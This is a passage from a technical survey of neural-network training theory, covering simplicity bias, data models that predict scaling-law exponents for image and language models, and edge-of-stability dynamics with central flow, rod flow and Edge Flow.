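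Refinetti and colleagues found in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) that image classifiers first rely on the average image of each class and on how pairs of pixels vary together, and only later on more complicated relationships. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024), Belrose and colleagues reached the same conclusion by editing images from one class to have the low-order statistics of another. Networks early in training classified the edited images as the second class. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the statistics changed the classification. The finding also agrees with the theory, since linear networks use only pairwise correlations, and the wide students of Zhou, Barbier and Goldt learn the linear and quadratic parts first.

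The order in which networks learn things depends partly on the dataset. In 2020 Guy Hacohen and colleagues found that classifiers with different architectures first learn to classify largely the same images, and stronger architectures then learn more. They also built synthetic datasets on which this shared order disappeared.

### The order of learning in language models

For text, the simplest statistic is how common each word is, or its unigram probability. A word's n-gram probability also takes into account the n − 1 words before it. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) describes earlier work in which the predictions of five GPT-2 models, differing only in their random seeds, first came to resemble unigram probabilities, then those of longer and longer n-grams. The paper itself found that models with different architectures,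 training data and sizes go through consistent phases. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024) similarly reports that transformers learn interactions among a few tokens before interactions among many.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, looked for steps in much larger runs. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 300 billion tokens of text and code, and recorded its loss on individual tokens in a fixed validation set. The overall loss fell smoothly, but the loss on a typical token stayed level, dropped over a short interval, and levelled off again. Models trained with different random seeds learned a given token at similar times. Many small steps that happen at different times can therefore add up to a smooth loss curve.

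These S-shaped drops only partly resemble the solution for a linear network. In the linear network, a weaker component is learned later and more slowly. The rise from 10% to 90% takes 0.55 units of time for a component of strength 4 and 2.2 for one of strength 1. Wang and colleagues found that early and late tokens had drops of much the same shape once aligned, and their equations give every drop the same width. This doesn't refute the linear model, because a token's loss may depend on several components, but it does show that the model's timing can't be applied directly to tokens. Wang and colleagues also obtained the learning times by fitting curves to completed runs, not by computing them from the text beforehand, as Saxe's formula would require.

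The evidence from images and text thus supports the solvable models mainly on their coarsest prediction, the order in which things are learned. Their predictions of exact times have succeeded only in small networks that come close to meeting the theory's assumptions.

### When the order changes

The order also depends on the optimizer. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyses a simplified version of Muon, the optimizer DeepSeek used. Muon adjusts each update to a table of weights so that all the update's components have the same size. In the two-component example, a and b then grow at the same constant speed for both components, so u = t² if they start near zero. The weak component finishes at time 1 and the strong one at time 2, whereas under gradient descent the strong one finishes first.

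This can affect what a network learns as well as when. In one experiment, seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output shared a hidden layer, and training covered only some of the pairings. SGD found a shared solution that also worked for the missing pairings. Simplified Muon fitted the training pairings equally well but failed on the others. The network was small and linear, so large models trained with Muon may behave differently. Wang and colleagues used Adam for their 1.5-billion-weight run, so it doesn't show whether models trained with Muon learn tokens in the same order.

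Networks sometimes never reach the later stages of learning. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes networks trained on data where a simple feature and several complex ones each determine the answer perfectly. The networks relied entirely on the simple feature. Scrambling it reduced their accuracy to chance, while scrambling the complex features made no difference. This may be because a neuron that detects a complex feature has little utility once the simple feature has removed most of the error.

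### What counts as simple

The prediction that networks learn simple things first is weak if researchers decide what counts as simple after seeing what the network learned first. Kalimeris and colleagues acknowledge that the right measure of complexity is unclear and may depend on the data, the architecture and even the initialization. They measured complexity by the number of convolutional layers, which is reasonable for images but of little use for text.

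In language, "simple" could plausibly mean either local or broad, so two opposite findings could both count as learning simple things first. The n-gram results suggest that models learn local patterns first. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) trained models on small artificial grammars and found that they learned broad, abstract categories of words before very local dependencies.

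Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, avoid this problem by fixing the measure in advance. They add the length of the shortest description of a rule to the length of the data's description given that rule. A complex rule is worth adopting only when there is enough data for its better predictions to save more length than the rule's longer description adds. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks switched from simple to complex features along the same path as an ideal compressor. However, the theory predicts what networks learn from different amounts of data, which isn't necessarily the order in which a network learns features within one training run.

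The solvable linear network has its own measure, the strength s, which can differ from simplicity. Dragutinović and colleagues added to each image of a handwritten digit a single bright pixel whose position revealed the answer. One pixel is a much simpler clue than the shape of a digit, yet a network trained with SGD relied on the shapes for most of the early training. When they made the pixel bright enough, the network relied on the pixel instead. The clue was just as simple as before, but its correlation with the answer was stronger.

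## Models of the data, and predicting scaling laws

Brightening one pixel changed what a network learned first, even though the architecture and learning rule stayed the same. A theory of training therefore can't predict much without some description of the data. The solution for linear networks requires the correlations between inputs and outputs, and the kernel formula for test error requires eigenvalues and a breakdown of the target. The true distribution of text or photographs is unknown, so theorists replace it with a model that keeps only a few of its statistics.

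Predicting scaling laws is a demanding test of such models. A scaling law is a power-law relation between a network's loss and the amount of data, weights or computation, and its exponent depends on the data, the network and the training procedure. A theory that correctly predicts the exponent before anyone has trained the network has probably kept the statistics that matter.

### What each data model keeps

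The simplest model draws every input from a Gaussian distribution, which is completely described by the averages of the coordinates and the correlations between pairs of them. Averages over random data are then easy to calculate, and the kernel learning curves and the overlap equations for student networks rely on this model. A Gaussian distribution fitted to photographs captures how strongly nearby pixels vary together, but its samples look like clouds, with no edges or objects. A Gaussian model loses even more of the structure of text, which consists of discrete words in a meaningful order.

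A data model with Gaussian inputs also needs a rule for the target y. In a single-index model, the rule is y = g(u · x), so y depends on the input x only through one hidden direction u. A multi-index model uses a few such directions. Theorists can then calculate how many examples a learner needs to find u, and the number depends heavily on g. If g(z) = z and the coordinates are independent with variance 1, the average of yx over the data is u, so even a crude learner finds it. If g(z) = z², as in the grokking experiment of Kumar and colleagues, that average is zero, because x and −x have the same y and their contributions cancel. The learner then has to examine products of pairs of coordinates. With D coordinates there are about D²/2 such products, which is why a fixed kernel needs so many more examples than a network that learns features.

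Index models capture the fact that most of the variation in an image is irrelevant to its label. But in these models the label depends on only a few directions in the input, whereas predicting the next word of a text depends on a huge number of patterns, a few common and most rare.

A model with a power-law spectrum has this long tail. It splits the target into components, as in the kernel formula, and their importance falls as a power of their rank. Spectra measured on image datasets roughly follow a power law. The model yields scaling exponents, but it reduces a dataset to two lists of numbers (the eigenvalues and the target's coefficients). In its basic form, it can't represent how learning one pattern may make another easier to learn.

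Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed a discrete version in 2023. In their account, a network learns separate skills, or quanta, and the share of the data that requires a skill falls as a power of the skill's rank. The smooth loss curve is then a sum of many small steps, each much like the step that Wang and colleagues found for individual tokens. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) lists three simplified settings in which theorists have since proved that this account holds. One is a large collection of parity problems, some more frequent than others. However, text doesn't come with a list of the skills it requires, and the account ignores how skills build on each other.

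Hierarchical grammars restore that dependence. In the random hierarchy model, a label expands into a short string of hidden symbols, each of these expands into a string of lower-level symbols, and so on down to the visible input. Every symbol has several interchangeable expansions. If each symbol expands into two others in one of two ways, three levels involve seven choices, so one label can produce 128 strings of eight symbols. With ten levels, it can produce 2¹⁰²³ strings. A learner can't memorize that many, but it can discover which pairs of symbols are interchangeable, because interchangeable pairs correlate with the label in the same way.

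Theorists can calculate how much data a network needs to discover each level of the hierarchy, and can explain why depth helps. The usual version of the model gives every string a tree of the same shape and makes all expansions equally common, unlike any human language.

### From a power-law spectrum to a power-law loss

Suppose component k of the target contributes an error of k^−(1+α) until the network learns it, and n examples teach the network the first n components. The remaining error is the sum over all later components, which an integral approximates:

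Σ_{k>n} k^−(1+α) ≈ ∫ₙ^∞ k^−(1+α) dk = n^−α / α

With α = 0.5, the error is 0.2 after 100 examples and 0.02 after 10,000, so a hundredfold more data cuts it tenfold.

The result depends on the assumption that a network learns n components from n examples. In the skills account, a network might instead need to see each skill a fixed number of times to learn it. If skill k appears in a share k^−(1+α) of the examples, the network learns only about n^(1/(1+α)) skills from n examples, and the error falls as n^(−α/(1+α)). With α = 0.5, the error falls as n^(−1/3), so 100 times as much data cuts it by a factor of 4.6.

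Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the calculation to model size and training time. They analysed a linear model that stands in for a lazy network with N weights, and assumed that the kernel's eigenvalues fall as k^−b. Unless the task is very easy, whichever resource runs short sets the loss:

- With n examples, the model learns about n components, and the error falls as n^−α.
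- With N weights, it can represent about N components, and the error falls as N^−α.
- With training time t, it learns the components whose eigenvalues are above about 1/t. There are t^(1/b) of these, so the error falls as t^(−α/b).

Computation is proportional to model size N times training time t. A compute budget C is best used when the errors from size and time are about equal, which requires t to grow as N^b. The loss then falls as C^(−α/(1+b)). In one simulated case, α was 0.5 and b was 1.25, so the loss falls as C^(−0.22). With ten times the compute, a developer should then train for 3.6 times as many steps and make the model 2.8 times larger. Measurements on language models also show that the best training time grows slightly faster than the best model size.

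The derivation starts from a power law in the spectrum of the data and obtains another power law from it. It doesn't explain why real data should have such a spectrum.

### Predicted exponents for image classifiers

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan tested the formula on ResNets that classified the synthetic images of CIFAR-5M as animate or inanimate. From the spectrum of the kernel at initialization, they measured b as about 2.0 and α as about 0.15, which gave a predicted exponent for computation of 0.15/3 = 0.05. They made this prediction without using a loss curve, and linearized networks followed it closely. At that rate, halving the loss takes about a million times more computation. Ordinary ResNets, which learn features, improved considerably faster.

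The same three researchers then allowed the features to change, in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024). Call the lazy exponent for training time r, so that r = α/b. When r is below 1, as it seems to be for most real data, the initial kernel suits the task badly and keeps growing throughout training. If the loss falls as t^−χ, the model's kernel grows as t^(1−χ). By time t the network has therefore made as much progress as a lazy network would make by time t^(2−χ). The exponent χ has to be consistent with this:

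χ = r(2 − χ), which gives χ = 2r/(1 + r)

For r = 0.5, feature learning raises the exponent from 0.5 to 0.67, and for very hard tasks it nearly doubles the exponent. When r is above 1, feature learning can still lower the loss but doesn't change the exponent. For the ResNet's spectrum, the formula implies that feature learning would raise the exponent for computation from 0.05 to about 0.07.

Bordelon and colleagues again calculated the exponents in advance from the initial kernel and the target. Four-layer networks learning functions on a circle followed the predicted slopes closely, for tasks on both sides of r = 1. Networks trained on a million synthetic handwritten digits did too. On CIFAR-5M, the loss followed the prediction at first and then fell faster. One possible reason is that the theoretical model can only recombine the features it had at initialization, while a real network can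 build new ones.

The formula also implies that an architecture with a better lazy exponent keeps its advantage once features change. If so, researchers could use a kernel calculation that takes little compute to rank architectures before training them, though Bordelon and colleagues think this needs much more testing.

### Predicted exponents for language models

These image results require a kernel. Cagnetta and colleagues calculate the exponent of a language model's scaling law without one, using two properties of the text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and how much uncertainty about the next token remains when the previous n tokens are known.

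1. Correlations between tokens n places apart shrink as n^−β. An estimate made from P training tokens has a random error of about 1/√P, which hides any weaker correlation. The model can therefore use context only up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)).
2. The uncertainty that remains given n previous tokens falls towards its final value as n^−γ.
3. If the model quickly learns to make good use of the context within its reach, the reach alone determines the loss. Putting the reach in place of n gives an excess loss proportional to P^(−γ/(2β)).

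They tested this on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each dataset they trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of text. The measured ranges below are 95% confidence intervals from fits to the first five points of the learning curve and to the longest stretch of it they used.

| Dataset | γ | β | Predicted exponent | Measured, first 5 points | Measured, longest fit |
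|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.172–0.198 | 0.177–0.195 | 0.149–0.175 (12 points) |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.116–0.166 | 0.132–0.155 | 0.147–0.161 (8 points) |

The formula predicts that training on 100 times as much TinyStories data would let a model use context about 14 times further back and cut its excess loss to 43% of its earlier value. The formula has no adjustable constants and agrees well with the measurements, although the measured TinyStories exponent drifts downwards as the fit includes more points. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the formula to fail once the useful context approaches the maximum length the model can read.

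They also checked the mechanism by rescaling the losses for different context lengths by the measured β and γ. The curves look quite different before rescaling but nearly coincide afterward. A LLaMA-style model was a partial exception, because its curves lined up best with β at about 0.65 instead of 0.88.

The prediction relies on trained models as well as word counts. Long strings of tokens hardly ever repeat, so nobody can measure the remaining uncertainty directly. Cagnetta and colleagues instead estimated γ from the losses of models trained on the most data. Different architectures gave similar values of γ, which suggests it is a property of the text. For WikiText, though, the central estimate rests on only three points. The useful context in these experiments was also a few tens of tokens long, while current models read contexts of more than 100,000.

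In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) address model size, which that theory leaves out. They start from Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency falls as a power of its rank. Their model predicts each token from the one before it and represents tokens by fixed random features, so its width limits how much it can store. The loss they derived from the width, the vocabulary size and the Zipf exponent closely matched experiments on two text collections. This is another prediction from the statistics of the data, but for a model much simpler than a transformer.

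### Scaling laws without power laws in the data

The theories above all trace the power law in the loss to a power law in the data. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, built a dataset without one. They linked 8,192 points at random with about 53,000 connections, generated walks that move to a random neighbour at each step, and trained two-layer transformers to predict the next point. The transformers' loss still fell as a power law. A power law fitted the loss's dependence on the amount of data with about 1/24 of the squared error of the best exponential curve.

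They then moved towards real language in stages. All the exponents here are averages of values fitted to finished runs, not predictions:

| Training data | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Sequences with the word-pair frequencies of web text | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text generated by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text generated by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
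| Web text (standard parameterization) | 0.35 | 0.51 |

So a scaling law doesn't require a power law in the data, but power laws may still matter for language. A learner that just counted the steps between points would have an excess loss proportional to 1/D after D tokens, because sampling error in a fixed table of probabilities shrinks at that rate. The random-walk exponents are fairly close to 1, while the exponents for web text are much lower. A long tail of rare patterns could explain why language models improve so slowly.

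The data exponent of 0.51 for web text is also about three times what Cagnetta and colleagues measured. The two groups used different datasets and training setups, and they also fitted their curves differently. Some loss is irreducible, because even a perfect model can't predict the next word with certainty. Suppose the loss is 2 + 2/√n, where n is in millions of tokens and the first 2 is the irreducible loss. The loss falls from 4 at n = 1 to 2.2 at n = 100. A straight line through those two points on log-log axes ignores the irreducible loss and gives an exponent of 0.13, although the true exponent is 0.5.

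Barkeshli and colleagues fit the irreducible part separately, and warn that leaving it out can reduce an exponent by more than half. Cagnetta's group used straight-line fits for both γ and the measured exponents. Their predicted and measured exponents may therefore agree even though both are too low to describe what happens with far more data.

Even with a careful fit, there may be no single data exponent to predict. Barkeshli and colleagues reanalysed the published runs behind the Chinchilla scaling law, a standard guide to sizing language models, and found that the exponent ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6 depending on model size. The usual formula uses one exponent for all model sizes, here 0.37, and fits noticeably worse.

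### Is the missing theory a theory of data?

Theories of networks have become sophisticated without explaining much about the strongest language models. One response is that theorists should have been studying the data instead of the network, because the complexity they need to understand is there. The no-free-lunch theorems support this. Averaged over every possible target, all learning algorithms do equally well on inputs they haven't seen, so a network can generalize only if the new examples share some structure with the old ones. The same network generalizes when trained on true labels but not when trained on random ones. Training a language model on more French probably improves its Italian more than its chemistry. A good theory of data would make it possible to calculate this from the texts alone, which nobody can do now.

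The same theorems show that a theory of data wouldn't be enough, because structure in the data helps only a learner whose inductive bias suits it. A program that stores its training examples and answers zero to everything else never generalizes, however orderly the data. Several results on scaling exponents also suggest that a theory of data isn't enough. Feature learning changes the exponent on a fixed image dataset. On the same web text, Barkeshli and colleagues found a model-size exponent of about 0.5 under μP instead of 0.35, though the batch size and context length changed too. Network theory has had limited success, and a theory of data may do no better, since natural data may have no compact description. Simon and colleagues conclude that the field needs both theories.

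The argument matters for AI safety because developers mostly try to align models by choosing their training data. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that this can't be reliable without an understanding of how structure in the data becomes structure in the model. They also stress that the data usually leave open several solutions that behave differently in new situations. The learner's inductive bias then determines which one it learns, and a bias towards simplicity may favour one that the developers didn't intend.

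The theory of Cagnetta and colleagues suggests one way to separate the role of the data from that of the learner. If a learner quickly exploits all the context within its reach, the text determines its scaling exponent, and architectures that meet this condition should differ only by constant factors. Transformers seem to meet it, while kernel methods and shallow networks probably don't. Some learners may do better than the formula predicts. On toy hierarchical data, convolutional networks can outperform transformers because they apply the same filters at every position, which lets them learn from distant context before its pairwise correlations rise above the noise.

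## Finite steps: where gradient flow fails and what replaces it

The kernel equation, the mean-field equation and the solution for linear networks all treat training as gradient flow, in which the weights slide smoothly downhill:

dw/dt = −∇L(w)

Under gradient flow the loss can never rise, because the chain rule gives dL/dt = −‖∇L‖². Gradient descent follows the current gradient in a straight line for a time η before recomputing it. If the gradient changes too much along the way, the weights overshoot, as happened in the one-weight network with η = 0.6.

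### The stability threshold

Classical optimization theory works out how long a step can safely be by approximating the loss near the current weights with a quadratic:

L(w + d) ≈ L(w) + ∇L(w) · d + ½ dᵀHd

The Hessian H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Its eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions, and the largest is the sharpness S. For a gradient step d = −η∇L, the second term lowers the loss by η‖∇L‖² and the third raises it by at most ½η²S‖∇L‖², so the loss falls whenever η is below 2/S. This result is the descent lemma. *Theoretical Insights on Training Instability in Deep Learning* (Wu, Wang and Fazel, 2025) calls it the cornerstone of optimization theory.

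Along a direction with curvature λ, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. With a learning rate η of 0.1, this factor is −0.9 for a curvature of 19 and −1.1 for a curvature of 21. The weight jumps across the minimum at each step in both cases, but after 50 steps its distance has shrunk to 0.5% of the initial value for a curvature of 19 and grown 117-fold for 21. In theory, the sharpness must therefore stay below 2/η, which is 20 here. In the time of one step, gradient flow would reduce the distance to 15% of its initial value for a curvature of 19 and to 12% for 21.

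### Training at the edge of stability

Jeremy Cohen, Simran Kaur and colleagues reported in 2021 that neural networks can train successfully even when the sharpness doesn't stay below 2/η. They trained networks by full-batch gradient descent with a fixed learning rate η. The sharpness rose to 2/η, then hovered there for a long part of training, while the loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling on average. They called the rise progressive sharpening and the regime that follows the edge of stability. Halving the learning rate doubles the level at which the sharpness hovers, so that level isn't a property of the task.

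Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, follow a typical run step by step. They trained a Vision Transformer, a transformer for images, on part of CIFAR-10 with η = 0.01, so the threshold was 200. The sharpness reached it around step 2,900. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction in growing swings, as the quadratic approximation predicts, and soon the loss was rising. The approximation predicts that training would then diverge, but the sharpness suddenly dropped below 200 and the swings died down.

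Gradient flow tracked the weights closely until the sharpness reached the threshold, but then the two paths separated. The flow never oscillates, so nothing stops its sharpness from rising past 200. Gradient flow can therefore match real training at the finest level, the path of the weights, only while the sharpness is below the threshold. Even that match is partly unexplained, because the known bounds on the distance between gradient flow and gradient descent grow exponentially with time and are far too pessimistic. No one has a general explanation for progressive sharpening either.

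### Why the sharpness stops rising

Alex Damian, Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee found the mechanism in 2022 by including one more term of the Taylor expansion. Let w̄ be the middle of the swing, u the sharpest direction and x the current displacement along it. Then

∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S

The first term is the ordinary gradient at the middle of the valley. The second drives the swing and changes sign with x, so its effects on successive steps nearly cancel. The third comes from the third derivatives of the loss and points towards higher sharpness. Since it depends on x², it has the same sign on both sides of the valley and its effects add up. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so every swing pushes the weights towards lower sharpness. This feedback is called self-stabilization. A quadratic loss can't produce it, because its curvature is the same everywhere.

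A loss with two weights, L(x, s) = ½sx² − ½s, is enough to produce the effect. Its sharpness at x = 0 is s. With η = 0.1, each step multiplies x by 1 − 0.1s and adds 0.05(1 − x²) to s. While x is small, s rises by about 0.05 per step, which mimics progressive sharpening. Once s passes 20, each step flips the sign of x and increases its size. When the size of x exceeds 1, s starts to fall, by 0.15 per step at x = 2. Once s drops below 20, x shrinks again. The two effects balance when s = 20 and x alternates between 1 and −1. Under gradient flow, x goes to zero and s rises forever.

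The extra term affects which solution training finds, because larger learning rates restrict training to flatter regions. Wu and colleagues describe a two-layer network with 1,000 ReLU neurons that learned to fit 30 noisy data points at learning rates from 0.01 to 0.5. Larger learning rates gave simpler functions, with fewer straight pieces. Gradient flow predicts the same function at every learning rate, so it omits the part of the inductive bias that comes from step size. However, flatness doesn't reliably predict test error, because very flat solutions can also overfit.

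Unstable steps can also make training faster. In logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, the curvature shrinks along with the loss, so training can start out unstable and still converge, whereas gradient descent on a quadratic always diverges if the step is too large. Suppose some line or plane separates the two classes perfectly. Wu and colleagues report that on some such datasets, any learning rate that lowers the loss at every step leaves a loss of at least order 1/T after T steps. If the learning rate is instead set in proportion to T, the loss can reach order 1/T², apart from logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors and constants, a thousand steps would give a loss of about a millionth instead of a thousandth.

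### Central flow

Predicting every swing is hard. Usually several eigenvalues reach the threshold. With k of them, the swings involve on the order of k² interacting quantities and are often chaotic. Cohen and colleagues model only the moving average of the path, which they call the central flow. For a single eigenvalue at the threshold, they derive it as follows:

1. Average the gradient over the swings. Since x averages to zero, the middle term of the expansion disappears and ∇L + ½σ²∇S remains, where σ² is the average of x².
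2. Following this averaged gradient changes the sharpness in two ways. The loss gradient raises it at a rate of −∇L · ∇S, and the swings lower it at a rate of ½σ²‖∇S‖².
3. In experiments the sharpness stays near 2/η, so the two rates must be equal. This gives σ² = −2(∇L · ∇S)/‖∇S‖².

The resulting equation is

dw/dt = −(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

Equivalently, the flow removes the part of the gradient that would change the sharpness. In the two-weight example, the formula gives σ² = 1, which matches the swings between 1 and −1. That example has nothing else left to learn, but in a real network the loss keeps falling along the remaining directions.

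When several eigenvalues are at the threshold, a matrix describing the size and direction of the swings replaces σ². Finding this matrix requires solving an optimization problem at every step, with the constraint that no eigenvalue exceeds 2/η. When all eigenvalues are below the threshold, the central flow is the same as gradient flow.

On the Vision Transformer, the weights stayed close to the central flow but drifted far from gradient flow. The formula for σ² also matched the measured size of the swings. The central flow predicts the average training loss by adding σ²/η to the loss at the middle of the valley. In the two-weight example, this sum is −10 + 10 = 0. The predictions matched smoothed loss curves on a variety of architectures. The loss at the middle falls steadily, so the ups and downs in the measured loss come from the swings.

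An older correction to gradient flow penalizes the squared size of the gradient. It gave only a small improvement below the threshold and failed above it. Standard models of minibatch noise share gradient flow's weakness because they reduce to gradient flow when the noise vanishes.

The derivation of the central flow assumes the sharpness's behaviour at 2/η without proving that gradient descent will produce it. In lecture slides for ELLIIT (2026), a Swedish research network, Cohen still calls the analysis non-rigorous and justifies it by its numerical accuracy.

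### Rod flow and Edge Flow

Once the sharpness reaches 2/η, the central flow holds it at exactly that value, whereas in real training the sharpness overshoots and then oscillates. Two other models let the size of these oscillations change over time.

Rod flow treats two consecutive settings of the weights as the ends of a rod. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, restate this earlier model of theirs, which has one equation for the rod's midpoint and one for a matrix Σ that records its direction and squared half-length. If one step of gradient descent takes a time η, the equations are

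dw̄/dt = −ḡ

dΣ/dt = (η/2)G − (2/η)Σ

Here ḡ is the average of the gradients at the two ends, and G is the average of each gradient's outer product with itself. Along the sharpest direction, the end gradients are about ±Sx once the swings are large. The first term in the second equation then makes x² grow at a rate of ½ηS²x², and the second term makes it shrink at a rate of 2x²/η. These rates cancel when S = 2/η, as expected.

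The original version of rod flow fails when training reaches the threshold. Marion traces this to the period before the swings have grown, when the gradients at the rod's ends are mostly the ordinary gradient at the midpoint. The growth term then hardly depends on x, so crossing the threshold doesn't cause exponential growth. In Marion's test on a small fully connected network, rod flow's sharpness drifted past 2/η just as gradient flow's did. Rod flow does track gradient descent if it is started well after training reaches the threshold.

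Marion's own model, Edge Flow, has separate equations for the midpoint w̄, the direction u and the size x of the swing:

dw̄/dt = −½[∇L(w̄ + xu) + ∇L(w̄ − xu)]

du/dt = 2[H − (uᵀHu)I]u

dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x

The first equation averages two consecutive gradient steps. It needs no separate sharpness-lowering term, because the gradients at the two ends of the swing already contain it. The second turns u towards the direction of greatest curvature (I is the identity matrix). The third makes the swing x grow when the sharpness is above the threshold and shrink when it is below. With η = 0.1 and S = 21, one step multiplies x by 1.1, as in the quadratic calculation. Together the three equations produce self-stabilization without assuming it. If x starts at zero it stays there, so simulations keep x above a small positive value.

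Marion trained a convolutional network, a ResNet and a Vision Transformer, with 293,000 to 661,000 weights each, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from four classes. The experiments used two losses for each network, and in all six cases Edge Flow followed the path of the weights and reproduced the overshoot in sharpness and the decaying oscillation that followed. Marion ran the central flow only for the convolutional network with squared loss. In that case the two flows stayed closer to each other than to gradient descent, which suggests that the choice between them matters mainly at the onset.

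Edge Flow gets the timing of the sharpness oscillations slightly wrong when it uses small substeps. It also has only one oscillation direction, which must rotate when several eigenvalues are at the threshold.

| Model | What it follows | Main weakness | Work per substep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central flow | Average path, and the spread of the swings in every unstable direction | Misses the overshoot at the onset | Top eigenvectors of H and an optimization problem |
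| Rod flow (original) | Midpoint and a matrix for the swing | Doesn't hold the sharpness at the onset | Gradients and matrix factorizations |
| Edge Flow | Midpoint, one direction and the size of the swing | Timing of the oscillations, single direction | Two gradients and one product of H with a vector |

Most of Marion's experiments used eight substeps for each real step, which raises Edge Flow's compute from about three times that of gradient descent to about 24 times. These models therefore help researchers understand training, but none reduces the compute needed to run it.

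Edge Flow also suggests a cause for the loss spikes at the onset. As x grows exponentially, the midpoint has to turn sharply, and a long step follows the turn inaccurately. On a small fully connected network, dividing each step into eight substeps removed the spike. Raising the minimum value of x also shrank it, because self-stabilization then started sooner. With η = 0.4, gradient descent diverged within a few steps, while Edge Flow with four substeps trained stably. These tests changed only the simulation, so similar changes, such as adding a little noise along the sharpest direction, have not yet been shown to help in large training runs.

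### One function behind the flows

Regis and Chewi connected the models using the edge coupling, a function of two weight settings that Litman introduced in 2026. Written in terms of the midpoint w̄ and half the difference between the settings, δ, it is

Ψ(w̄, δ) = ½[L(w̄ + δ) + L(w̄ − δ)] − ‖δ‖²/η

Setting both derivatives of Ψ to zero gives the points where gradient descent stands still or alternates between two settings. In the two-weight example, with the swing along x, Ψ is ½(s − 20)x² − ½s. Moving s downhill and x uphill on Ψ gives the growth and feedback described above.

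The same recipe, descending in w̄ and ascending in δ, gives a corrected rod flow. In the sharpest direction, δ now grows at a rate of (S − 2/η)δ, which repairs the failure at the onset and matches Edge Flow's law for x. To get the central flow, Regis and Chewi replace the loss in Ψ with its local quadratic approximation and solve for the swings that keep the sharpness within the limit.

Rod flow and the central flow differ in how much of the motion they average out. The weights jump from one side of the midpoint to the other at every step, the size of these swings rises and falls more slowly, and the midpoint drifts more slowly still. Rod flow averages over only the jumps and keeps the rise and fall in their size. The central flow averages over both, so it leaves out the overshoot, but this isn't an error if the aim is to predict the long-term path.

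The shared derivation also produced new rod and central flows for momentum and for Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. On a fully connected network trained with AdamW (Adam with weight decay), both flows levelled off at the right sharpness and tracked the weights better than a flow without oscillations.

### Negative curvature and the edge in language models

Most of this evidence comes from small networks trained on all their data at every step. In *Does LLM Pre-training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the quadratic approximation on language models with 43 million to 787 million weights. They trained the models with AdamW and minibatches, mainly on web text, and examined over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 runs. At a checkpoint, they froze the quadratic approximation and simulated further training on it.

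The simulation diverged at any learning rate because the Hessian had negative eigenvalues. In a direction with curvature −1, each step multiplies the displacement by 1.1 if the learning rate is 0.1 and by 1.01 if it is 0.01, so a smaller learning rate slows the divergence but can't prevent it. The curvature of the real loss changes as the weights move, and real training stayed stable. Throughout Cai and colleagues' experiments, the most negative eigenvalue after the initial warmup was at most a tenth of the sharpness in magnitude, so they call this regime the edge of convexity.

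This failure affects the quadratic's predictions over many steps. The descent lemma still holds because it needs only an upper bound on the curvature. Moving along a direction of negative curvature also lowers the loss.

A single minibatch is unreliable for measuring these eigenvalues, because its most negative curvature overstates the whole dataset's and points in a direction almost unrelated to that of the next minibatch. Cai and colleagues therefore used a method that draws a fresh minibatch at every step.

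To look for the edge of stability, they cancelled the negative curvature with a penalty and repeated the simulation at various multiples of the real learning rate. This locates the stability threshold directly. The formula 2/S no longer suffices, because curvature varies between minibatches and AdamW rescales every direction. In one example the simulation was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the real learning rate and diverged at 1.2 times. Many checkpoints at every model size were similarly close to the threshold, but there were exceptions:

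- **Low learning rates.** Training left the edge when the learning rate dropped. After a modest drop it could return, but after a large one it stayed stable for the rest of the run.
- **Small batches.** Runs with batch sizes of 512 and 1,024 spent more time at the edge than runs with 256. Below a certain size, simulations after the early phase were stable at every learning rate tested.
- **Excessive learning rates.** With a peak learning rate of 0.04, the threshold averaged only a tenth of the learning rate in use. Training survived but ended with a higher loss.

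The batch size at which the edge of stability appears varied across five text datasets. It tended to be larger for datasets where training could use large batches without harming the final loss. Cai and colleagues ran that comparison only on their smallest model, so the thresholds may not carry over to larger ones. Still, the results limit where theories of full-batch training apply. A model of the edge may describe the middle of a language-model run well but be unnecessary near the end, when developers usually lower the learning rate.

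### Other optimizers and Muon

Each optimizer has its own version of the 2/η threshold, which depends on how it rescales gradients and combines past ones. In *The Road Taken*, Lee and Lee (2026) derived a general formula for this threshold and tested it with 13 full-batch optimizers, training a five-layer network on CIFAR-10. They divided the measured sharpness by the predicted threshold, so a ratio of 1 means a perfect match. Heavy-ball momentum, Adam and AdamW had median ratios of 0.95 to 0.97. For plain gradient descent, the ratio rose from 0.90 to 1.62 as the learning rate increased. AdaGrad, which keeps shrinking each weight's steps as gradients accumulate, reached 21.07.

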